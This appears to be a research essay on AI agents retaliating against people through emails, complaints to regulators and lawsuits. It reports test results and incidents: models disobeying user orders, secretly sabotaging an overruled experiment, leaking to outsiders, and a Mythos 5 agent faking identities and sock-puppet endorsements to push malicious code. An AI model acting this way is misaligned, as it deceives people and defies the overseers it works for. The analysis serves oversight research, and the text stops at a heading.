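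One scenario comes close to this kind of message. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his startup, and helps him notify investors that $180,000 is left to share out. In one run, it found records showing that this figure left out $35,000 paid to Marcus's account, and it passed the facts to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it wrote to investors and warned them not to rely on the notice.

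GPT-5.5 had evidence for its accusation, and its messages protected people whom Marcus was cheating, so many readers would call this whistleblowing. For Marcus, though, it worked the same way retaliation would. An agent decided on its own that certain people should know something damaging about him, picked those with the power to respond, and wrote to them against orders. In another run of the scenario, the same model refused to send the original notice, and in yet another it helped Marcus hide the payment.

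In a second scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI project, and the project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. The model interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. It targeted the experiment rather than the project lead, for instance by changing files or placing the work on hold, so agents do not necessarily turn against people who overrule them.

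Lynch and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their rates because they searched deliberately for failures, adapted the scenarios to particular models and ran each model only 20 times. Their results are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not to rank models.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an agent tried to manipulate real people by writing to them under false names. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking exercise: find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

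Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol setting up network infrastructure, so the evidence about messages to people comes from Mythos 5.

One agent caused most of the trouble in a single sustained effort. It mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise and decided to get malicious code into it, which required a maintainer's approval. It researched the maintainers, opened an account under an invented identity and submitted the code as a routine fix. It also emailed both maintainers under false names and sent them files.

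SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent argued with him in the public discussion, altered the code and kept pressing for approval. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and thought it helpful. Willison (2026) reproduced a summary of the model's reasoning, which included a plan to delay this comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

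Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies from two accounts had made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

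The agent was trying to finish its task, and Demir was an obstacle to this. Nothing suggests that it wanted to punish anybody. Its response still resembles a campaign against an employee in that it tried to discredit him to the person who had to decide. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the deception by AI agents that the evaluation group METR had documented before this incident was aimed at automated graders.

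#### The institute's caveats

AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, since its own choices had made the behaviour possible. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. But some agents also broke the limits when they had the correct instructions.

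AISI was also unsure what the model believed. At one point the model reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how alignment failures, in which a model doesn't reliably act as intended, had contributed. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) described one of AISI's tests. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The model attacked just as often. Sometimes it agreed that the attack would be harmful but carried on anyway, and sometimes it insisted that the target was simulated.

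That makes ignorance a weaker explanation but does not rule it out, because the replays really were tests and the model may not have believed the added sentence. Anthropic also ran its own replays, and Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These replays started from a chosen point in the original run, so 83% is not the general rate at which Mythos 5 begins such attacks. Still, the gap between models suggests that the set-up was not the only cause.

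Outside experts disagreed about how surprising this was. Willison was not surprised, given the open internet access and missing filters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that if you ask an AI system to hack, "it hacks", and that she worried more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, took the behaviour itself more seriously, pointing out that similar incidents had occurred at several companies, all of which had strong financial reasons to prevent them. Mitchell's point does not reduce the concern about offline retaliation, because a vindictive operator would also be asking the agent to do harm, and this agent devised the false identities without anybody suggesting them.

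### Agents that email strangers

AI agents can now contact strangers outside a laboratory and without a restricted model like Mythos 5. On the platform iLands, agents do small jobs to earn the tokens they need to keep running. KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026), a public radio segment, reported that these agents have their own email addresses. In August 2026, apparently because of faulty code, many of them wrongly concluded that they were about to run out of tokens and began emailing people to ask for work.

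On 12 August Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, asked on X whether others were getting emails from AI agents that claimed they might die soon without help. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* reported that the agent that emailed him had asked for financial support and said it chose him because he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics". Other agents wrote to two researchers on AI minds, Cameron Berg and Henry Shevlin, about their papers. In September an iLands agent called Driel offered KALW a story and explained that it had no previous work to show because it was only days old.

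Carl Brown, a software engineer, told KALW that when an agent meets an obstacle, it keeps asking the language model what to do next and tries each suggestion until it runs out of tokens. Emailing a stranger is one such suggestion. After a refusal, an agent could plausibly contact the target's employer as the next thing to try, even if its operator had not planned a campaign.

These agents also chose their recipients fairly carefully. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, the software developer JayJay described leaving a comment in a Hacker News thread with more than a thousand comments. Two agents found it, read his product's website, located his email address and wrote to him. The first, from iLands, offered a $20 report on his competitors. The second, from Organ, contrasted his remark that customers were switching to his product with the 40% discount on his website and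 asked him to explain. The matplotlib agent had built its charge of hypocrisy in much the same way. An agent would only have to change the wording and the recipient to turn a sales email like this into an accusation.

The emails were polite, however, and many of the senders admitted to being agents. One agent that wrote to the security expert Schneier listed rules it had to follow, including never claiming to be human (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The AISI agent, by contrast, showed that a model can pose as several people. Whether an agent discloses that it is an AI depends partly on its operator's instructions, and an operator who wants to hurt somebody has no reason to require disclosure.

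### What recipients do

The people who received openly labelled emails mostly treated them as curiosities. Ord asked whether others had received the same thing, KALW assigned a reporter to find out who Driel was, and Schneier and JayJay published theirs. But the programmer Rob Pike was furious when an agent from a project called AI Village sent him a thank-you note in December 2025. Willison sympathised, writing that such notes from AI systems can't possibly feel meaningful. These recipients follow technology closely, and most of them had little at stake. A manager who receives an accusation about an employee has more to lose by ignoring it, but a label saying the email came from an AI agent would at least give the manager an easy reason to doubt it.

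Without the label, an agent's email may look more credible than it is. JayJay observed that accurate personal detail in a message was once a sign that somebody had spent time on it. An employer may still assume that a person who cites dates, projects and quotations in a complaint must know the employee. The profiling experiments of Chen and colleagues showed that an agent can collect that kind of detail in minutes.

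#### Employers

Employers who receive an accusation from outside have reasons to look into it, but also reasons to dismiss it. They know the employee but not the sender, and an inquiry takes time. Many accusations also concern disputes unrelated to the job. An employer who learns that a programmer was rude to a contributor on a volunteer project, for example, may reasonably decide not to get involved.

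An employer that ignores an allegation of fraud, harassment or danger to the public may face a lawsuit or a scandal if it proves true, so it may open an inquiry even if it doubts the sender. In most of the United States, employers can also dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a company that mainly wants the emails to stop can dismiss the employee without deciding whether they are true. Employees with a union or a contract that requires a fair procedure are better protected, and so is anyone whose manager already knows about the dispute.

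The precedents on outside pressure are mildly reassuring. The companies whose services Mika's harasser used mostly acted against him, and the matplotlib project stood by Shambaugh. But both attacks were public, so the people deciding how to respond could see who was behind them and how that person or agent behaved. A personnel department that receives a private email lacks that context, and the target may not learn what the email says.

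An accusation against a person is also harder to check than code. Demir could settle the argument by running the program in isolation, but an employer has to question people, look through records and perhaps suspend the employee in the meantime. Even if a deceived employer acts in good faith, an employee left without pay for a month would be harmed much as Sheila White was.

#### Several invented senders

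Complaints from several apparently unconnected people suggest that something is wrong more strongly than a single complaint, which is easy to write off as a grudge. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that an employee has mistreated members of the public, and that a complaint is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. After one complaint, the manager should put the chance at about 14%. After three independent complaints, it rises to about 59%, because each one multiplies the odds by three.

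If one agent wrote all three complaints, the second and third add no evidence. If the agent would have complained whether or not the employee had done anything, the first adds none either, and the chance that the employee did something wrong remains 5%. A manager who believes the complaints came from three real people will therefore greatly overestimate that chance, even if their reasoning is otherwise sensible.

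A human can invent witnesses too, but has to keep their styles and stories distinct and reply when somebody writes to one of them, which an agent can do with little effort. The AISI agent kept up its false identities when challenged, changed its story when Demir caught it out, and had one account thank the other for its "independent verification". Two accounts were enough to shake the confidence of a technically skilled person who had the evidence in front of him. This is one person's recollection of one argument, and a manager might be more or less suspicious.

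The tactic is weak because invented people have no history to check. A manager can ask for a phone call, a receipt or the date of a meeting, and can check whether the complainant has ever dealt with the company. Demir and the maintainer held out because they judged the code itself rather than the number of people vouching for it. An employer can likewise ignore the number of complaints until it has confirmed that the complainants exist.

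#### Colleagues and family

Colleagues have less power than an employer, but they can act on what they read without following any procedure. They can stop inviting the person to join projects or quietly pass the story on. A message to family members may do all its harm when they read it. If Kyle Johnson's wife had been real, Claude's email to her would have hurt him even if she did nothing in response.

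The harm these messages can do depends heavily on what the agent knows. A true secret can damage a marriage no matter who reveals it, but a spouse can often tell when one is invented. Agents will find few damaging secrets on public pages, so the greater risk comes from an agent with access to somebody's email, as in the 2025 experiments. Even a message that reveals no secret can frighten a family, because it shows that the sender knows who they are and how to reach them.

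### How the channel measures up

Agents can already send these messages on their own. The iLands agents chose recipients and wrote to them, and the AISI agent did so under names it had made up. Sending an accusation takes no further technical skill, so the main uncertainty is how readily a current model would write one with its usual safeguards on. Anthropic's reported progress on its blackmail tests suggests that some models have become less willing, but GPT-5.5's messages about Marcus show that a model may still write to people against orders when it thinks it is justified.

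Persuading someone in authority to act is much harder than sending them a message. In the AISI incident, the one person whose approval the agent needed refused it, despite the emails and the fake endorsement. An employer might be easier to persuade, because a manager who suspends the wrong person mostly harms the employee, whereas a maintainer who approves bad code harms their own project. Serious allegations that an employer cannot quickly disprove seem most likely to succeed, especially against people on insecure contracts.

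An agent can write a different letter to each of twenty of a target's contacts for very little money, while a human would spend an evening on it and risk looking obsessive. If each recipient had a 2% chance of acting, and they decided independently, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of them would act. But recipients who know each other will discuss the letters, which could expose the campaign or make it look as if there is a scandal. Either way, the target has to spend time explaining, perhaps to people who had never heard of the dispute.

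To send these messages, an agent strictly needs only an email account, which it can hold without borrowing a person's name. Emailing police or regulators requires little more. The operator can still shut the agent down, and the email provider can close the account, but neither can recall a message that an employer has already read. An agent can therefore do most of what an anonymous human letter-writer can, but less than an accuser who signs a real name, comes in for an interview and has a reputation that the employer can check.

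## Complaints to regulators, professional bodies and police

A regulator that receives a formal complaint may have to log it, assess it and ask the person it names to respond, whereas an employer can delete a stranger's email. An agent does not have to convince anybody that its accusation is true, because staff have to deal with any complaint that concerns something their organization is responsible for and is in a form it accepts.

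Some gatekeepers are more exposed to complaints than others. Doctors and lawyers need a licence that a professional body can take away. Officials may have to explain themselves to an ombudsman, an office that investigates complaints about how organisations treat people. Academics who review papers usually work for a university with a misconduct procedure. A volunteer maintainer like Shambaugh needs no licence to reject code, so an agent would have fewer places to complain about him.

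Such procedures often apply no matter who or what wrote the complaint. In Britain, the public body Acas publishes a code on workplace grievances, which are formal complaints by employees. According to Mondaq's *How AI Is Changing The Face Of Workplace Communications*, the code requires employers to investigate grievances thoroughly and fairly even if AI generated them. A stranger's agent could not use this route, because only employees can raise a grievance.

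### One procedure from intake to closure

Ireland's Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman handles disputes between consumers and financial firms. A customer must first complain to the firm, where a member of staff has to answer. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the customer can go to the ombudsman, whose office checks that the firm has had a chance to respond and that the ombudsman has the power to consider the subject. The complaint may then go to mediation or end in a legally binding decision.

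The Irish Times' *Record number of complaints made to Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman* (2026) reported that the office received 7,004 complaints in 2025 and closed more than 6,000. Just over 3,100 did not get past the first stage. Of these, almost 1,300 came from people who had not first used the firm's own complaints process, 877 were outside the ombudsman's jurisdiction, and 830 were resolved or withdrawn before a full assessment. Complaints took an average of 8.3 months to close.

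These early checks would stop many complaints from an agent, which would not normally be a customer of the firm. A complaint that gets past them can occupy the firm's staff for months even if it has no merit. In one unusual category, tracker mortgages, whose interest rates follow a central bank's, the ombudsman issued binding decisions on 115 complaints and did not uphold 111 of them, but somebody had to answer them all.

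Banks have departments to handle complaints, but a professional regulator's case usually concerns one named person, who may have to answer it themselves while their livelihood is at stake. Other bodies can also be slower. Haines's *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* reported that investigations by the public services ombudsman for Wales took 53 weeks on average.

### What models do when they find wrongdoing

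Researchers and hobbyists have tested whether models will contact the authorities unprompted, though the tests involved apparent crimes rather than grudges.

Interest in the question began with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. *What can be learned from scary demos?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which the model had to generate audit logs for internal documents and sometimes used a command-line tool to email the media and the FBI. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, explained that the model did this after testers had told it to "take initiative" in enforcing its moral values and shown it evidence of wrongdoing. The blog post *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* attributed most of the resulting outrage to people who had misunderstood these preconditions.

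The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to run the same kind of test on other models. It gives a model evidence of misconduct and tools such as email or a command line, then measures how often the model contacts the authorities or the press. Willison reran the test and concluded that the behaviour was less specific to Claude than people had assumed. In July 2025, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* repeated Browne's claim that xAI's Grok 4 reported suspected wrongdoing every time.

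A forum post by Martelletti, *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?*, reported that Claude Opus 4 contacted authorities in 90% of runs and Grok 4 in 100%. Grok 4 also wrote to the media in 80% of runs. Martelletti called the prompt neutral but said it told models to act "in the interest of public welfare", which is considerable encouragement to report. These second-hand rates describe models that were shown strong evidence of a crime, a very different situation from having a code contribution rejected.

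#### Results for 2026 models

Lynch and colleagues' 2026 simulations included a reporting scenario in which Atlas, an agent working for an AI company, finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety claim. Atlas raises the problem internally, and the leadership reviews it and tells Atlas to drop the matter. The researchers counted only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

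| Model | Runs with unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 1 of 20 each |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 20 each |

In total, the models made nine disclosures in 260 runs, or about 3%. Here the company's leaders had considered the evidence and given a clear order, so the low rate doesn't show that models have become far more restrained since SnitchBench. The samples are also small, so a model with no disclosures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

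In the run the researchers describe in most detail, Atlas, played by Claude Opus 4.5, tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then sent Jenny, a junior researcher, a link to evidence, offered her every document it had, and drafted a question that she posted to researchers at other companies. It also warned her about the risk to her job and told her that she did not have to act.

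An AI model played Jenny, so a real employee might have refused. But the tactic matters for this channel because a real employee's complaint would pass identity checks that might stop an agent. The researchers gave no rate for the tactic because they had no reliable automatic way to score coaching.

Developers' written rules discourage this behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to pursue goals of their own such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and names whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. Both passages cover a model acting on its own initiative, so they may not prevent it from filing a complaint its operator ordered.

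#### The claim about ChatGPT and the FBI

In September 2026 a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, the original post was removed, but screenshots kept circulating. In them, ChatGPT appears to admit that it searched the account for FBI contacts, wrote to them and received confirmation from Gmail. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and its article included no response from OpenAI.

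The story remains unverified without the sent email or confirmation from somebody who received it. Screenshots are easy to forge, and even genuine ones would contain only the chatbot's description of what it had done, which could be wrong. Some commenters called the story fake because they thought ChatGPT could only chat, but an assistant with access to an email account may well be able to send email. Nothing in the story suggests that the chatbot was retaliating.

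OpenAI reports some users to the police, but its staff decide which ones. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the usual number at about 15 to 30 cases a year. An email that a model sends by itself would bypass that staff review.

### Sincere reports and retaliation

A sincere report is meant to expose or stop wrongdoing, while a retaliatory one is meant to punish somebody for a decision. Either kind can be true or false. After a reviewer rejects a paper, its author may search the reviewer's own work for plagiarism and find it. A well-meaning agent may misread a spreadsheet and accuse an innocent person. An operator with a grudge could also feed false evidence to a model, which would report it in apparent good faith.

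A body that receives a complaint can check the facts, but it has little evidence about the motive. It does not see the operator's instructions or the agent's logs, and it may not know about the earlier dispute unless the target mentions it. A target who says the complaint is revenge may be right, but a guilty person would probably say the same. The body can't reject every complaint from someone with a grudge, because those people often know the most about the target.

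The risk that human whistleblowers take is some indication of their sincerity. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% had reported for apparently moral reasons and only 13% had done so anonymously. Reporting harmed the career prospects of 43–57%. Known cases may make whistleblowers look better than they usually are, but someone who signs their name and risks their job is at least taking the accusation seriously. An AI agent has no career to risk and may sign an invented name.

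*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes separate, authorised channels for reports by machines, with screening, verification and protection against abuse. This could work for agents that identify themselves, but an agent posing as a member of the public would presumably keep using the public form.

### The rise in AI-written complaints

Many people already use AI to make complaints. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, surveyed nearly 500 European executives, in-house lawyers and human resources leaders in August and September 2026, and 74% reported an increase in AI-assisted workplace complaints, grievances or legal claims (Littler, 2026). Colletta (2026) reported the finding in November in *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise*.

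This measures how many respondents noticed an increase, not how large it was. They may also have misjudged which complaints AI helped to write, and Littler sells advice to employers who are worried about complaints. Still, public bodies describe the same trend. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints to British local authorities had grown from about two pages to about 20. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) relayed her account and reported that the longest complaint she knew of ran to 200 pages.

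Ombudsmen have reported increases as well:

| Body | New complaints | Change |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | Nearly 3,500 in 2025 | Up 54% in a year |
| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | 228,600 expected in 2026–27 | 15% more than budgeted |
| The Property Ombudsman (UK) | First half of 2026 | Up more than 50% on the first half of 2024 |

All three bodies named AI as one of the causes. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* also cited household finances, and Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, pointed to housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights. The European Ombudsman noted in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* that chatbots contribute partly by telling people where to complain. The blog post *Generative complaints* found a broad upward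 trend in figures from a dozen complaint-handling bodies, but no sign that any of them had formally analysed AI's part in it.

These figures show that complaints have become easier to write, but not that agents are filing them on their own. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 potential cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which AI caused a surge in demand for public services. They attributed most of the surge to language models producing text cheaply. An agent could also do the research and submit the complaint. A Computer Weekly columnist estimated that having an agent research, write and submit a council tax appeal would take one click and cost about 12p.

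### Minutes to write, hours to answer

A complaint takes up its target's time and money and causes worry, even when it fails. Made-up but plausible numbers can show how AI changes this burden. Suppose a person needs four hours to write a complaint, or 15 minutes with a chatbot, and an operator needs one minute to tell an agent to do it. Suppose also that the target needs 12 hours to find records, take advice and write a reply, and that half of all complaints get far enough to require a reply. Each complaint then takes the target six hours on average.

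Somebody who writes by hand therefore spends four hours to take up six hours of the target's time. With a chatbot, each minute the complainant spends takes up 24 minutes of the target's time, and with an agent, each minute takes up six hours. An agent that complains on its own initiative takes none of its operator's time.

Early dismissal reduces the burden on the target, but an agent can offset some of that reduction by complaining to more bodies. The next table keeps the 12-hour reply and assumes the agent complains to ten bodies that decide independently.

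| Share of complaints that require a reply | Average cost to the target of all ten | Chance that at least one requires a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 hours | 99.9% |
| 10% | 12 hours | 65% |
| 1% | 1.2 hours | 10% |

Few gatekeepers answer to ten bodies, and several complaints to the same body would soon look suspicious. Even if staff rejected all ten complaints, handling them at 45 minutes each would take seven and a half hours.

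Actual costs can be much higher than in this example. Media Drum World cited a start-up founder who expected to spend about £30,000 defending a dismissal at an employment tribunal, though the founder is a party to the dispute and a tribunal case costs more to answer than most complaints. AI may save the target time, but it does less to relieve the worry of having a case open for eight months. In Littler's *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026), about half of the employers that had seen a rise said they were using AI to review or answer complaints.

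### What stops a complaint

Early dismissal of complaints is the main protection for targets. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* reports that complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54%, but the inquiries it opened rose by only 19% because most complaints fell outside its mandate. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service gained new powers in October 2026 to dismiss unsuitable cases, and it plans a registration stage to check complaints before a caseworker sees them. These filters catch complaints sent to the wrong body, but an agent that has read the rules can avoid that mistake.

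Schmitz and colleagues distinguish between a surge in the number of requests and a rise in the complexity of each one. Capping how many requests a person may send helps with the first but does little about a single 200-page complaint. Some employers have therefore introduced suggested page limits or standard forms, according to Mondaq's *The Rise Of AI-generated Workplace Disputes*. Davies reported in *The Rise Of AI-generated Grievances* that Australia's Fair Work Commission, which rules on employment disputes, restricted one claimant's AI-generated submissions because they had become too long and repetitive.

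Meetings are harder for an agent to get around. The Acas code requires employers to meet an employee who raises a grievance, and Mondaq's *How Can Employers Adapt To AI-assisted Grievances And Appeals?* recommends an early conversation in which employees explain the problem in their own words. Lawyers suggest this to help make sense of long complaints, but it would also expose a complainant who does not exist. But an ombudsman with thousands of cases can't meet every complainant, and many complaints are handled entirely in writing.

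Requiring complainants to verify their names makes it much harder for an agent to file retaliatory complaints, but it also deters frightened employees with something important to report. A body that accepts anonymous complaints can still require evidence that it can check before contacting the target. That would remove many unsupported accusations, but not a misleading selection of true facts like the one the matplotlib agent assembled.

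Penalties for false complaints work only on people. Knowingly making a false report to the police is a crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries. Mondaq reported that employers are adding reminders to their grievance policies that employees are accountable for what they submit, so that nobody can blame AI for a false allegation. When an agent files the complaint, these penalties have the same weakness as anti-doxxing laws, because an operator who never read the complaint can deny knowing that it was false.

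An agent can also burden a public official without accusing them of anything. British public bodies must answer freedom of information requests by a legal deadline, and the regulator's position is that requests drafted by AI still count, according to Media Drum World. Authorities can refuse some repeated, near-identical requests and organised campaigns. An agent could vary the wording and the questions, but it would then have to keep its requests from looking coordinated.

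### False emergency calls

The most dangerous false reports describe an emergency at someone's home. Police have time to check an ordinary complaint, but a dispatcher who hears that lives are at risk may have minutes to decide. Officers may arrive armed and expecting violence, and people have died as a result of such calls. Even a response to a genuine concern can cause harm. In the discussions that Mint described, OpenAI said a reason for caution about referrals was the distress police can cause by arriving unannounced at a young person's home.

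Early dismissal offers little protection here, because the harm happens before anybody has established the facts. The target does not have to be a licensed professional or an employee, so a volunteer maintainer is as exposed as a doctor. A wrong address also puts strangers in danger, which makes the errors in Dupré's searches much more serious. The whistleblowing tests gave models email and command lines rather than access to emergency services, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would make a false call. An operator who wanted to make a false call could do so without an agent.

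### How much an agent can do with a complaint

An agent can probably submit a complaint on its own to any body that accepts email or online forms. In the 2025 tests, models contacted authorities without being asked, though only in simulations and usually about serious wrongdoing. The ChatGPT claim, if true, would be the clearest example outside the laboratory. Retaliatory complaints are more likely to come from an agent whose operator tells it to complain, or from one that finds an official form while looking for ways to reverse a refusal.

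A complaint to a regulator, professional body or police force is more likely than an anonymous letter to an employer to get a response from somebody with power over the target, because staff have a duty to assess what they receive. A penalty is much less likely than a response. Many complaints fail at intake, and a body that investigates will usually want evidence before it suspends a licence or disciplines an official. A gatekeeper may still prefer approving a request to spending months answering a baseless accusation, so the complaint could pass the *Burlington* test even if it never leads to a penalty.

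People have always been able to retaliate by putting someone through a complaint process, but they had to spend an evening writing and risk a penalty for lying. An AI agent removes most of the writing time and makes it less likely that anyone will be penalised. It still needs an email account and often a name, a postal address or a signed declaration, which an operator or a willing employee like the simulated Jenny would have to provide. A human complainant can also testify at a hearing, which serious cases often depend on.

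## Court filings and legal threats

A regulator can close a weak complaint before the target hears about it, but the target of a weak lawsuit usually has to seek its dismissal. Once somebody has delivered the papers, the defendant must respond by a deadline or risk losing without a hearing.

An agent can write a letter threatening a lawsuit and draft the complaint. Filing and serving the suit also require a plaintiff, a signature and a way to deliver the papers.

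### One federal case, step by step

Suppose a software maintainer in Ohio rejects an agent's code and publicly calls it spam. The agent drafts a defamation suit seeking $80,000 in the name of its operator, who lives in Texas. A US federal court can hear the case because the two people are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff must be a person or organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to sue. Rule 11 requires the plaintiff's lawyer to sign every filing, or the plaintiff personally if they have no lawyer. The signature certifies that the filing is not meant to harass anyone and that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will. An agent could type its operator's name, and a clerk would have no obvious way to tell. But a signature the operator did not authorise is a forgery, and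 a friend who is not a lawyer cannot sign for the operator.

Filing costs $405, made up of a $350 statutory fee and a $55 administrative fee that took effect in December 2023. An agent with a bank card could pay it. Plaintiffs who cannot afford the fee can ask the court to waive it, but they have to declare their finances under penalty of perjury, and the judge must dismiss the case if it is frivolous.

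The plaintiff then has 90 days to have the complaint and a summons served on the defendant. Anyone aged 18 or over who is not a party may do this, usually by handing the papers to the defendant or leaving them at the defendant's home with a suitable person who lives there. An AI agent cannot serve the papers itself, though it might hire a process server. The plaintiff can also ask the defendant by post to waive formal service. Defendants who agree get 60 days to respond instead of 21 and avoid a possible bill for the cost of service.

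The maintainer now has to file an answer or ask the judge to dismiss the case, even if the claim is absurd. Someone who assumes that a suit written by a bot is a prank might ignore it, but if no response arrives in time, the plaintiff can ask the clerk to record a default. The clerk can then enter judgment for a fixed debt based on a sworn statement of the amount owed, but in a defamation case a judge would have to set the damages, which may require a hearing. The maintainer can ask the court to set the default aside, but needs a good reason and probably a lawyer.

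The law requires a human, or an organisation run by humans, as plaintiff and signatory. An agent might fake both for a while, but the court papers must still be formally delivered to the defendant unless the defendant waives service. US marshals deliver them when the court has waived the filing fee. If the case goes to trial, somebody will probably have to testify under oath.

### Small-claims and online courts

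Small claims courts are easier to enter. Legal Aid of North Carolina's *A Guide to Small Claims Court* (2020) states that anyone aged 18 or over can start a case and usually doesn't need a lawyer. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *A Citizen's Guide to Small Claims Court* (2025), magistrates decide disputes over up to $10,000, usually within a month of filing, and their decisions are binding. The North Carolina Judicial Branch provides standard forms for these cases and requires plaintiffs to file in the county where the defendant lives, so an agent would need to know its target's county.

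| Stage | Federal case above | North Carolina small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Free-form document | Standard form |
| Delivery | An adult outside the case, unless the defendant waives it | The sheriff or certified mail |
| Defendant's reply | In writing, usually within 21 days | Not compulsory before the hearing |
| If the defendant does nothing | Possible default judgment | The plaintiff must still prove the claim |
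| First appearance in person | Perhaps months later, or never | The hearing, usually within a month |

A fake plaintiff would find a small claim easier to start but harder to keep going, because somebody has to appear at the courthouse within weeks. Companies may send a representative, often an employee who knows the facts, according to the UNC School of Government (2021). Lawyers also call this human representative an agent.

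An online court can also remove the early hearing. In England, a claimant can claim a fixed sum of money through a web form, and the court posts the claim to the defendant. If the defendant does not respond in about two weeks, the claimant can request judgment without a hearing. A judgment that the defendant does not pay promptly can stay on a public register for six years and make it harder for them to borrow. The claimant has to sign a statement of truth, and lying in one can be contempt of court. Even so, a system like this gives an agent with a browser its best chance of obtaining a judgment without anyone appearing in person.

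### Finding a plaintiff

In the United States, software cannot sue in its own name because it lacks legal capacity, which means it cannot be a party to a lawsuit even if somebody has wronged it. People often call this a lack of standing, but standing in the strict sense means having suffered an injury that a court can remedy. To bring a lawsuit, an agent therefore has to find a willing plaintiff, deceive someone into suing, or invent a plaintiff.

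#### A willing plaintiff

Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, gave an agent he called Baby Mia, on Meta's Muse platform, access to his company's Facebook pages. International Business Times UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reported that Meta's systems flagged the agent's activity as a possible hack and suspended the pages for about a week. Thomas said that more than 100 messages followed, and that the agent sent all or nearly all of them. The recipients were lawyers, journalists, politicians and several public bodies, including the FBI.

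According to etailment's *Metas KI-Agent Baby Mia verklagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar* (2026), the agent also threatened Meta with legal action and filed the suit in the Oconee County court. The claim includes at least $25,000 in lost work. Thomas wants that amount tripled under a state law on unfair business practices, according to HeadTopics' *US-Unternehmer klagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar nach KI-gesteuerter Sperrung*. He got his pages back after Senator Tim Scott's office intervened, but is continuing the suit.

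This is the closest known case to an agent taking a refusal to court, though it depends heavily on the owner's account. In Heute's *KI-Agent klagt seinen Schöpfer Meta*, Thomas said he had done nothing himself and left the whole matter to the agent. International Business Times UK reported only that the agent helped prepare the paperwork. Either way, Thomas had a legal identity and a loss to sue over, and he wanted the case to go ahead. He also had to consent before the senator's office could use his data. The defendant was a large company, so the case does not show how an individual would have coped.

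#### The Moltbook lawsuit

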